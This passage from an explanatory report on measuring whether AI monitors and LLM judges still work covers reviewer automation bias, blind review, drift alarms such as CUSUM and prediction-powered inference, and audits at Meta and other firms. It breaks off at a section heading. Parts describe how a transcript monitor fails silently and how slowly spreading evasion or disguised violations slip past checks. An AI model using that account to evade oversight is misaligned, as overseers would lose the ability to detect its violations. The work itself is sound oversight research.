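Experience reduces deference, but studies differ on how much protection it gives. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. In the model, they copied 63% of the false alarms. The table sets the copying rates from both radiology experiments side by side. The mammogram figures are the gap between accuracy with right and with wrong suggestions, as before. The mammogram study's reported figures include no unaided readings, but the brain-scan study had them, so its figures are the fall from the unaided rate as a share of that rate:

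| Readers | Copying, mammograms | Copying, brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 60% | 63% |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 22% |
| Very experienced | 37% | 0% |

The brain-scan figures are rough because they come from 30 readings per group. In both experiments, an operator who replaced senior reviewers with junior ones would see agreement rise for reasons unrelated to the AI.

The evidence on workload is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice, sometimes under time pressure. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to overturn a correct judgment about whether the percentage exceeded 25%. Time pressure did not change this share, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is lower than the rates in the other experiments, but its denominator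 includes the many assessments in which the advice was correct. By the same measure, the 23 answers that the dermatology physicians wrongly gave up are only 3% of their decisions.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer can check a flagged joke in seconds, while a 200-page record of an AI agent's work might take an afternoon. Agreement is therefore likely to be most inflated on the items that are hardest to check, where an independent opinion would be most valuable.

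Long runs of correct verdicts should increase reviewers' trust in the AI, which is why the mammography experiment opened with ten correct suggestions. But every radiologist saw the same opening, so the experiment does not show how much difference those ten suggestions made.

In these experiments, explanations mostly did not help people notice the AI's mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solving visual puzzles saw the AI's answer and then its explanation. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation.

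Citations had a stronger effect on the dermatology physicians, who rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Their ratings may partly reflect how plausible the wrong answer already seemed to them.

Jain and colleagues compared several displays. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict and reasoning together cut the odds of a correct human rating by about half. Showing the verdict with a confidence score cut them by 30%. The reduction from showing the verdict alone was not statistically significant. The results with and without the confidence score are too close to show that the score itself did harm.

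Jain and colleagues also warned people in several places on the screen that the AI could be misleading. In a further test, they offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for ratings that were at least 80% accurate. People still over-relied on the AI in both cases.

Asking reviewers how confident they are is unlikely to reveal whether they are deferring to the AI. Schroeder's annotators reported more confidence when they saw suggestions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, but their confidence did not vary with the system's accuracy.

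### Distrust

People can also trust an AI too little. Brady and colleagues, writing for radiology societies, call this "algorithmic aversion" and describe it as the opposite of automation bias. Reviewers who have just seen a monitor make an embarrassing mistake may stop relying on it, even if such mistakes are rare and the monitor is as good as before.

Agreement would then fall even if the monitor had not degraded. If reviewers who used to copy 30% of verdicts stop copying altogether, observed agreement drops from 93% to 90%, the rate when reviewers judge independently. If they also overrule one verdict in ten without considering it, agreement drops to 81%. An operator could easily conclude that the monitor is failing and retune it.

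The milder form, in which people ignore good advice, was common in the experiments. The dermatology physicians kept their own wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA had the right one. Another of Jain and colleagues' displays showed two AI-written arguments for opposite sides. People who saw it did no better than unaided raters even when the AI's own verdict was right, perhaps because they skipped the long text.

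Active rejection was rare. In 473 decisions, the physicians had already given the correct answer before seeing that CORA agreed, and they then switched to a wrong answer in only 6. None of these studies staged a visible failure and then measured trust over the following days, so they provide little evidence on how long any resulting drop in trust would last.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers record one verdict before they see the monitor's and another afterwards. Operators can then calculate agreement from the first verdict and act on the second. The first verdict has to be locked, as in *RITE*. Only that verdict is independent of the monitor, because reviewers can still be swayed after committing to an answer. The dermatology physicians also committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, and they still abandoned a third of their correct answers in cases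 where CORA was wrong.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had seventy American clinicians diagnose written cases either before or after seeing an analysis by a customised GPT-4. Both groups scored higher than clinicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Once the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions, these clinicians were also faster, taking 631 seconds per case compared with 723.

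The trial also showed that clinicians' answers can influence the AI's. Clinicians who judged first had to enter their answers into the system, and the AI then tended to repeat them. The AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases where the clinician went first, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where the AI went first. Operators who want a meaningful agreement rate must therefore also hide the reviewer's verdict from the monitor.

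Hiding the verdict prevents it from influencing the reviewer's answer, and some production systems hide it from a first reviewer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, hiding the labels made annotation take about 50% longer, and the researchers went back to showing them for the remaining 160 texts. But reviewing without the AI's output is not always slower. Schroeder's annotators took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

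The larger drawback of blind review is that it leads to worse decisions. At Google DeepMind, the most accurate arrangement used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used the majority verdict of people who had seen its search results and quotations. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when those people worked unaided and 87.7% for the AI alone. Showing reviewers the evidence without the verdict is a useful compromise for making decisions, but it is less suitable for measuring the monitor because reviewers may not see a source that the monitor failed to find.

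Operators can limit these costs by hiding the verdict on a random fraction of reviews and revealing it once the reviewer has answered. The hidden reviews estimate A and the others give S, so the operator can calculate q as (S − A)/(1 − A). Starting from 30% copying and 90% independent agreement, the two rates together distinguish cases that look alike in ordinary sighted review:

| What changed | Agreement, verdict shown | Agreement, verdict hidden |
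|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 90% |
| Monitor degrades | 86% | 80% |
| Monitor degrades, copying rises to 65% | 93% | 80% |
| Only copying rises, to 65% | 96.5% | 90% |
| Reviewers stop copying | 90% | 90% |
| Reviewers stop copying and overrule one verdict in ten | 81% | 90% |

If a team reviews 3,000 items a month and a blind review takes 50% longer, hiding the verdict on a tenth of them adds 5% to the team's time. Those 300 blind reviews are enough to detect a fall in agreement from 90% to 80%, but not the much smaller falls that a loss of sensitivity causes when violations are rare. The method also requires a queue with both flagged and unflagged items, because reviewers who receive only flagged items already know the verdict.

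### Beyond the laboratory

The people in these experiments worked for minutes or hours. Schroeder's annotators spent 35 minutes on average, and the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes. Reviewers who do the job for months learn how the monitor tends to behave, but they also become bored, have quotas to meet and may have to explain to a manager why they overruled it. Short experiments do not show the net effect of these differences.

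Wrong advice was also far more common than it would be from a good monitor. The share was 12 in 40 for the mammograms and 3 in 6 for the altered recommendations in Pakistan, while the monitor in the running example is wrong on about 2% of transcripts. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, so people could defer more to a monitor that is nearly always right than these figures suggest. On the other hand, radiologists may defer less in a clinic than in a study, because accepting a bad suggestion there may harm a patient.

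Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool of people in several waves, which provides some evidence on the effects of practice. The accuracy of unaided raters across all the sentences rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last. But greater skill did not make the AI's verdicts safe to show. In the last wave, on the sentences where the AI was least confident, seeing the full display of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made people significantly less accurate overall than working alone, which it had not done before.

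Even so, these were repeated short sessions of paid online work. A hospital study that tracked readers' agreement with an AI over three months is closer to the conditions in which most operators measure agreement.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer watching for drift across many cases. Monitoring an AI by its agreement rate means using records from real-time oversight for systemic oversight. A hospital may have good reason to show its radiologists the AI's verdict on every scan, since this can help them treat the patient. But it then needs a separate set of readings by radiologists who haven't seen the verdict to find out whether the AI still works.

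## Statistics of detection: how soon a failing monitor would show

The agreement rate varies a little from week to week by chance, so a team that collects blind readings needs a rule for deciding when a fall is large enough to act on. This rule is an alarm, and its quality depends on how often it goes off while the monitor is healthy and how long it takes to go off once the monitor has degraded. With a fixed number of reviews, a stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

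### Control charts

GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a Python package for evaluating AI systems, explains why running a significance test at the 5% level every week fails. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in t weeks is 1 − 0.95ᵗ, which is 40% after ten weeks and 93% after a year.

A control chart sets a stricter limit. The operator measures the mean and standard deviation of a statistic while the monitor is healthy, then investigates any week when the statistic is more than three standard deviations from that mean. Netflix's weekly acceptance band for its judges has a similar form.

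Suppose faultless reviewers read 2,000 random transcripts a week. They disagree with a healthy monitor on an average of 41.6, with a standard deviation of 6.4, so the chart's upper limit is just under 61. A healthy monitor exceeds this limit by chance about once in 400 weeks. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% while specificity stays at 98%, the average rises only to 49.6 disagreements. The chart then has about a 6% chance of going off each week, so the average wait for an alarm is 16 weeks. In that time the monitor misses 8,000 violations, compared with the 1,600 a healthy monitor would miss.

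### The cumulative sum chart

A control chart judges each week alone and so ignores a run of slightly bad weeks. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds them up. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, use one for AI that reads mammograms. To detect an increase, the formula is

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

where xᵢ is this week's value, μ is the healthy mean and k is an allowance, often half the shift the operator wants to detect. The maximum with zero stops good weeks from building up credit against later bad ones. Kundu and colleagues raise an alarm when the sum passes four standard deviations.

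In the example, the shift to detect is eight disagreements, so k is 4. Each week the operator subtracts 45.6 from the count and adds the result to the running sum, and the alarm threshold is 25.5. The weeks after the fault might look like this:

| Week | Disagreements | Minus 45.6 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 47 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 55 | 9.4 | 17.2 |
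| 5 | 49 | 3.4 | 20.6 |
| 6 | 53 | 7.4 | 28.0 (alarm) |

No single week comes near the control chart's limit of 61. This CUSUM goes off after about seven weeks on average instead of 16, and still gives a false alarm only once in several hundred weeks.

Adding up small excesses also works for gradual decline, but it has two limits. A shift smaller than the allowance adds little to the total, because the allowance is subtracted each week. And if the operator keeps recalculating μ from recent weeks, a slow decline becomes part of the baseline. Kundu and colleagues instead fix the mean and standard deviation before deployment.

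*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on randomly audited cases. An alarm would lead to a review of the judge, the system it evaluates, the rubric and the case mix, since any of them could be the cause. It also warns against simply switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs, because that may remove a safeguard. Hospitals have similarly charted radiologists' agreement with imaging AI.

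Charting each reviewer separately can narrow down the cause of a change in disagreement. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, a study of AI that outlines organs for radiotherapy, looked for shifts and trends across a whole department. It found one shift, for the upper arm bone, and could not link it to automation bias or a change in the data. The study suggests that automation bias may be easier to see user by user. If disagreement changes for only one reviewer, the monitor is probably not at fault.

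### The drift detection method

Computer scientists have developed their own alarms for models that learn from a stream of data. Gama and colleagues published one of the best known, the drift detection method (DDM), in 2004. After every labelled item, it updates the model's error rate p and the standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i), where i is the number of items so far. It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and declares drift at three. The model then starts learning again from scratch, using the items that arrived since the warning.

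Because p averages over all items so far, a new fault changes it slowly after a long healthy period. After ten healthy weeks of 2,000 reviews, DDM would take about 14 more weeks to detect the loss of sensitivity in the example. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, considers methods that track errors better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring because they depend on labels.

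Recent benchmarks show that such alarms can be unreliable. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) ran several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 items. With default settings, DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the runs where nothing had changed, and none of the settings tested eliminated its false alarms. ADWIN, which compares recent items with older ones, had fewer false alarms but missed 60% of the changes on one type of stream.

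*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that they generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. The results also depended heavily on the model being monitored. On one dataset, the CUSUM detector missed between 30% and 60% of the drifts, and DDM's false alarms were 238,456 items apart with one classifier and 1,408 apart with another. An operator therefore can't rely on a published false-alarm rate and has to measure the rate on data from their own monitor while it is healthy.

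Automatic retraining can also make a failing monitor harder to detect. According to *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), cumulative alarms can miss even a strong drift when a classifier adapts quickly, because its errors fall again before enough accumulate to trigger an alarm. An operator who retunes a monitor at every dip in agreement could similarly prevent evidence of a recurring fault from accumulating.

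### How many reviews it takes

A sample-size calculation shows why the agreement alarm is so slow. To detect a change in a proportion from p₁ to p₂ with 80% probability, using a test at the 5% level, the operator needs this many items in each period:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. When sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, agreement with a faultless reviewer falls from 97.92% to 97.52%. The difference is 0.004, and dividing by its square gives about 22,000 reviews before the change and 22,000 after it.

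Sensitivity itself changes by 0.4, a hundred times as much. The same formula gives a required sample of about 20 true violations per period. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample needs about 2,000 transcripts to include that many.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | True violations needed per period | Random reviews needed to find them | Random reviews needed if the operator watches only agreement |
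|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| 70% | 62 | 6,200 | 84,000 |
| 80% | 200 | 20,000 | 327,000 |

The reviews are the same in both cases, but an operator who keeps the true violations separate gets a usable answer from at most about a tenth of the reading.

Reviewer error makes agreement even worse at detecting a failing monitor. With the fallible reviewer from the earlier examples, detecting the fall to 50% sensitivity takes about 135,000 reviews per period, more than the monitor's entire weekly stream. The direct comparison still works if someone carefully rereads the roughly 75 transcripts this reviewer flags in every 2,000.

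Operators can detect a failing monitor sooner by choosing which decisions to review. In the weekly sample of 2,000 random passes described earlier, the number of violations rises from about two to ten when the monitor's sensitivity falls to 50%. A control chart that alarms at seven or more violations would have an 88% chance of detecting the drop in the first week, and would give a false alarm about once in 190 weeks. With the same number of reviews, the chart of disagreements had a 6% chance of detecting the drop in the first week.

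Stratified sampling further reduces how much reviewers have to read. In the earlier example, the 5,000 passes that scored closest to the threshold contained 80 of the 100 misses. If new misses follow the same pattern, the share of violations in this group rises from 1.6% to 8%, and about 175 reviews per period are enough to detect the change. This advantage disappears if the monitor scores the new misses as completely harmless.

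### Adding AI verdicts to a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference reduces how many transcripts people have to read by having a second AI judge all of them, then correcting its estimate with a random sample that people also judge. Suppose the second AI estimates that the monitor is wrong on 2.5% of 100,000 transcripts. On a random 2,000 of these, the AI's judgments give an error rate of 2.6%, while the human reviewers' judgments give 2.1%. The AI overstates the error rate by 0.5 percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 2.0%.

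The correction keeps the estimate unbiased no matter how poor the second AI is, but a better AI makes the estimate more precise. A refinement called PPI++ gives the AI's verdicts less weight when they are uninformative. If the verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 with the truth about the monitor's errors, the number of reviews needed to detect the loss of sensitivity falls from 22,000 to about 12,500, which is still six times the number needed for a direct comparison of sensitivity.

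Weekly checking also needs an alarm whose overall chance of a false alarm stays limited however often the operator checks. GLIDE's guide describes a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets each week that the error rate has risen above the tolerated level. If it has not, the odds never favour the gambler, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. If the operator raises the alarm only at 20 units, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the monitor's whole life, rather than 5% every week.

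Podkopaev and Ramdas applied this kind of guarantee to deployed models in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). Their alarm ignores harmless changes in the data, but it relies on true labels alone. Zhang, Cai and colleagues added AI labels in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). Their method computes a lower bound on the average error rate since launch and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the highest plausible error rate at launch by more than a set tolerance.

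In one test, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model as it answered questions that became harder partway through. Each step supplied one human label and 15 AI labels. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm went off at about step 500, or about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the AI labels. With human labels alone, it went off at step 530. In a test with images, a version that used no human labels had not gone off when the test ended. Adding AI labels therefore shortened the delay modestly, while having a few human labels determined whether the alarm went off at all during the test. These runs also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than most operators would accept, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delays.

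GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* shows how averaging over the whole history can delay an alarm. It simulates a chatbot whose true rate of false statements is 28%, below the tolerated level of 30%, with 20 human labels and 100 AI verdicts each week. Over 50 weeks without drift, a fresh test every week gave four false alarms and the valid method gave none. In a second run, the true rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The valid method did not raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate had reached about 55%. GLIDE's guide recommends averaging over recent weeks only if the operator wants a faster response.

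Human labels can also correct a judge's score for the system it evaluates, as in the Rogan-Gladen estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues) adds a confidence interval that accounts for random variation both in which items the judge scored and in which labelled items the operator used to measure the judge's error rates. In simulations, the 95% interval contained the true score about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected score almost never did. Fiedler similarly asks evaluators to state which sources of random variation their intervals account for.

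Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected AI judge gives a more precise answer than the human labels alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both, even in the most favourable case, where half the items are positive. None of the seven judges they tested on votes between chatbots was good enough. By their formula, the healthy monitor in the running example also falls short. At a 1% base rate, correcting the monitor's flag rate with randomly chosen human labels estimates the base rate with 2.6 times the variance of counting violations among those labels.

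Like any Rogan-Gladen correction, their method gives wrong estimates if the judge's error rates have changed since people labelled the data. Prediction-powered methods avoid this by taking new labels in every period, but those labels must be correct and come from a random sample of the stream.

Selective review breaks the random sampling requirement. If people label only flagged transcripts, they correct the second AI's mistakes on those transcripts but not on the ones that passed. A disguised violation that fools both the monitor and the second AI is then missing from the estimate. Letting reviewers see the monitor's verdicts breaks the requirement that labels be correct. If reviewers copy 65% of those verdicts, they record only about a third of the monitor's errors. The guarantee against false alarms does not help here, because the danger is a missed failure.

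### Signals that need no labels

The easiest signal to collect is the share of items the monitor flags, since an operator can chart it without reviewers. The healthy monitor flags 2,880 transcripts a week, with a standard deviation of about 53 from chance alone. If sensitivity falls to 50%, the count drops to 2,480, more than seven standard deviations lower. A control chart would show this in the first week, though real streams vary more than chance alone would predict and need wider limits.

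The drop is hard to explain. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from a pneumonia detector that normally flags 0.1% of X-rays and suddenly flags 5%. Assuming pure label shift, they prove that the mix of verdicts changes if and only if the base rate does. Their estimator calculates the new base rate using the same algebra as Rogan and Gladen's, but for any number of categories, so a loss of sensitivity also shows up as a fall in the base rate.

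A steady flag rate is no more reliable. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% while the base rate rises from 1% to 1.83%, the monitor still flags 2,880 transcripts a week, but it misses 917 violations instead of 100. Both changes could easily happen together when a new way of evading the monitor spreads among users.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) charted the findings of two commercial AI products on chest X-rays from British hospitals. Its CUSUM charts adjusted for patients' age and sex and looked for a doubling or halving of the odds of each finding, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Most findings stayed stable. The study shows that such charts are practical, but not how well they detect faults, because it did not measure diagnostic accuracy and neither product had an update during it.

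Input drift tests compare new items with older ones. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30-day periods without drift. The population stability index, a common industry measure, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 items a day, on 12 days with 150, and almost never with more than 250. Maximum mean discrepancy, another test, gave few false alarms but missed nearly every real shift.

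Even a well-calibrated input test can respond to harmless drift and miss harmful changes that leave the inputs looking the same. In Oda's benchmark, an input-only detector gave no false alarms but missed every case of concept drift. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually weakened the link between two variables that a classifier relied on. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but three families of input test did not reliably raise an alarm.

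Disagreement among several models comes closer to measuring errors. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, generate many slight variations of a model's last layer. They check whether the variations disagree with the model more on new data than they did on old data. They compared this method, D3M, with others on three datasets where the model's accuracy really had fallen. With 50 unlabelled items and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the methods detected the fall this often:

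| Method | Heart disease records | Photographs | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's outputs (Lipton and colleagues' test) | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier trained to tell new inputs from old | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron (disagreement among retrained models) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The input classifier was the best method on the heart records but useless on the photographs. The two disagreement methods were more consistent. On hospital records where accuracy had barely changed over the years, D3M also gave fewer unnecessary alarms than the other methods.

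Models can agree and still be wrong. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to check a commercial AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The commercial AI was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of these, but all five made the same mistake on the other 138, nearly a quarter of its errors. Most of those 138 scans showed very small bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking the level of agreement over time to detect drift. However, that level would not fall if new inputs caused all the models to make the same errors.

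### Which faults each signal catches

Because agreement depends mostly on specificity when violations are rare, it reveals a surge of false alarms much sooner than a rise in misses. If the monitor's specificity falls from 98% to 97%, about 4,000 blind reviews per period are enough to detect it, and a fall to 95% takes about 600. The table applies this and the other results to four kinds of fault:

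| Signal | Surge of false alarms | Sudden loss of sensitivity | Evasion that spreads slowly | New definition of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agreement on random items | Yes | Only with tens of thousands of reviews | Rarely | If it changes many verdicts |
| Violations found among sampled passes | No | Yes | Yes, with a CUSUM | If it adds new violations |
| Flag rate | Yes | Yes, if the base rate is steady | Often hidden by a rising base rate | No |
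| Input drift tests | If inputs change | If inputs change | Sometimes | No |
| Disagreement among models | If the models react differently | If the models react differently | Not if it fools them all | No |

An operator can combine a flag-rate chart, which dates a sudden change to within a week, with a sample of passes that shows whether misses have increased. But running more alarms raises the chance of a false one. If five independent alarms each have a 5% chance of going off falsely in a year, there is a 23% chance that at least one will.

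Slow evasion is the hardest fault to catch. Suppose sensitivity falls by one percentage point a week while faultless reviewers read 2,000 random passes a week. A CUSUM that subtracts 3 from each week's count of violations, and goes off when the sum exceeds 6, gives a false alarm about once a decade. This CUSUM would take roughly three months to detect the decline, by which time sensitivity would be just under 80%.

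## Production studies: AI judges checked against audited human labels

All of these alarms detect a fall from a healthy starting point. Meta ran an AI judge for more than a year before anyone compared it with independently audited labels. The first comparison showed that the judge did no better than chance on one of its two main tasks. Kaiwen Luo and Ming Gao of Meta reported this in September 2026 in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*.

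The judge monitors business agents, which are chatbots that answer a merchant's customers using the merchant's catalogue, price list and written procedures. It reads whole conversations and looks for two kinds of failure. In a model failure, the chatbot could have helped but did not. In a knowledge gap, the merchant had never supplied the facts the chatbot needed. Meta can fix the first kind itself but can only ask the merchant to fix the second. Luo and Gao score the judge by Youden's J:

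| Audit | J, model failures | J, knowledge gaps |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Final reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human reviewers, final audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

### A year at chance level

At a J of −0.022, the judge flagged conversations with a model failure slightly less often than conversations without one. It would have misled anyone who used it to compare chatbots. If a new chatbot version had cut the true failure rate by 10 percentage points, the judge's flag rate would have risen by 0.2 points on average. At the final J of 0.550, the flag rate would have fallen by 5.5 points.

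The judge is a panel of narrower judges, each of which answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the chatbot invented a fact, and fixed rules combine the answers. Luo and Gao write that every component metric had looked acceptable. They do not publish those figures, but judges that look accurate individually can easily form an inaccurate panel. If only 2% of conversations contain a given fault, a component judge that catches a fifth of those and passes 95% of conversations without it is right 93.5% of the time. If five such judges make independent false alarms, and the panel reports a failure whenever any of them raises a flag, the panel wrongly flags 23% of conversations that have no fault.

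Human reviewers working alongside the judge had also been correcting its mistakes, which kept the combined process useful but hid how little the judge contributed on model failures.

Luo and Gao give no sample sizes or confidence intervals for these audits, but the rise from −0.022 to 0.550 is too large to explain by chance. Even if each audit had covered only 20 conversations with a model failure and 20 without, the rise would be nearly three standard errors. Its cause is much less certain, because Meta changed the guidelines, the judge, the reviewers' training and the audit samples during the study and had no comparison group. One company's experience proves that a judge can run for over a year with acceptable-looking metrics while failing at a main task, but it can't show how common such judges are.

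### Agreement and fidelity

Luo and Gao argue that agreement between reviewers is different from fidelity, which is how well labels match an audited reference. They point to reviewers who at first mark almost every conversation as sound, and so rarely disagree but find almost no failures. Suppose one conversation in ten contains a failure and two reviewers pass everything. Their agreement is 100%, but their J is zero. Now suppose that after training, each catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations. If their errors are independent, their agreement falls to 87% while their J rises to 0.65, so a manager who watched only agreement would conclude that the training had failed.

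*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) evaluates content moderation labels separately for "reliability", measured by Cohen's kappa between labellers, and "correctness", measured against a "golden set" labelled by policy experts. If reliability is high but correctness is low, the labellers probably all misunderstand the policy in the same way and need retraining. If reliability is low, the policy itself may be unclear.

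### Escalating disagreements

Meta compares the judge's label with that of a blind first reviewer. If the two match, the label is final; otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a few experts can overrule them. Meta also adds "golden jobs", conversations with known answers, to the reviewers' normal queue without telling them, to measure the reviewers as well as the judge. A disagreement can lead Meta to correct a label, rewrite a guideline or change the judge.

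TikTok labels videos in a similar way. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that labels a video alone when it is confident. Otherwise a person labels the video too, and if the two disagree, a second person casts the deciding vote. TikTok uses people rather than additional models for these checks because additional models often give the same label as the first, so their votes add little.

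Sending only the disagreements to experts saves their time, but it misses cases where the AI judge and the human reviewer make the same error. Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution or discrepancy analysis, and the FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests specifically discusses its problems. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for evaluating tests without a perfect reference, notes that methodologists typically advise against the practice because it produces biased estimates.

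The transcript monitor from the earlier examples shows how large the bias can be. When the healthy monitor and the fallible reviewer make independent errors, a faultless escalation reviewer corrects nearly all of them, and the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 92% instead of 90%. When their errors overlap as much as possible, the monitor is right in all 1,090 disagreements, so the escalation reviewer always sides with it and the final labels match its verdicts exactly. The monitor then appears perfect, although each week it misses 100 violations and raises 1,980 false alarms.

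Operators can find such errors only by rechecking some cases where the monitor and reviewer agreed. TikTok's quality team does something close to this by sampling labels the model decided alone at the same rate as it samples human labels. Luo and Gao audited the judge on live traffic against independently reviewed labels, but they don't say how many of the audited conversations the judge and reviewer had agreed on.

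### Comparing the judge with its reviewers

By the final audit, Meta's judge had overtaken the human reviewers at finding knowledge gaps and was close behind them at finding model failures, but both differences are uncertain. If each score came from 100 conversations with a knowledge gap and 100 without, the judge's 0.133 lead on knowledge gaps would be about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

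Luo and Gao also tracked J daily for one chatbot in one locale over four and a half months, with each reading covering the previous 14 days. Unlike in the first set of figures, the reviewers stayed ahead of the judge on knowledge gaps and still led by 0.29 at the end. Luo and Gao conclude that the ranking of reviewers and judge is unstable, and they see this as a reason to keep both.

The combination of the two did best in a separate test, which asked whether the chatbot had completed the customer's task. The published percentages for one chatbot fit a sample of 78 conversations, 26 of them completed:

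| Who decided | Completed tasks recognised, of 26 | Uncompleted tasks marked as completed, of 52 | Right overall, of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 14 | 7 | 59 |
| Reviewer alone | 19 | 18 | 53 |
| Combined workflow | 20 | 8 | 64 |

The combined workflow got five more conversations right than the judge did. Even if it corrected five of the judge's mistakes and made no new ones, chance would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. On a second chatbot, the workflow was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for either the judge or the reviewer alone. Together, the results make a real benefit plausible but are too weak to show its size.

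Shopify's *Building production ready agentic systems* treats the agreement between human experts as the highest score its judges can reach. One judge's kappa with the experts rose from 0.02 to 0.61, while the experts' kappa with each other was 0.69, according to theaiengineer's newsletter article *How Shopify Built Sidekick*. Human agreement limits how closely a judge can match those people, but not how often the judge is right. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor labelled 522 summaries of customer-support conversations. An LLM judge matched the auditor better than the majority of three human annotations did on almost every measure. An operator who stops improving a judge once it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other may stop too early.

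Meta's audits also found that reviewers on one product caught only 24% of knowledge gaps, which Meta raised to 81% after an investigation. On another product, the share of failures that reviewers caught rose from 58% to 80%. Meta tested reviewers against known answers every two weeks and reassigned reviewers more than 70 times as a result. Luo and Gao present these improvements as recoveries from incidents and don't claim to have isolated a cause. Recall would probably have risen somewhat anyway, because Meta investigated when it was unusually low.

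Under the agreement formula, reviewers who catch fewer than half of all violations agree more often with a judge as it gets worse at finding them. At a reviewer recall of 24%, each additional gap the judge missed would have raised the expected number of agreements by about 0.5, whereas at 81% it would have lowered it by about 0.6.

### When the reviewers' score became unmeasurable

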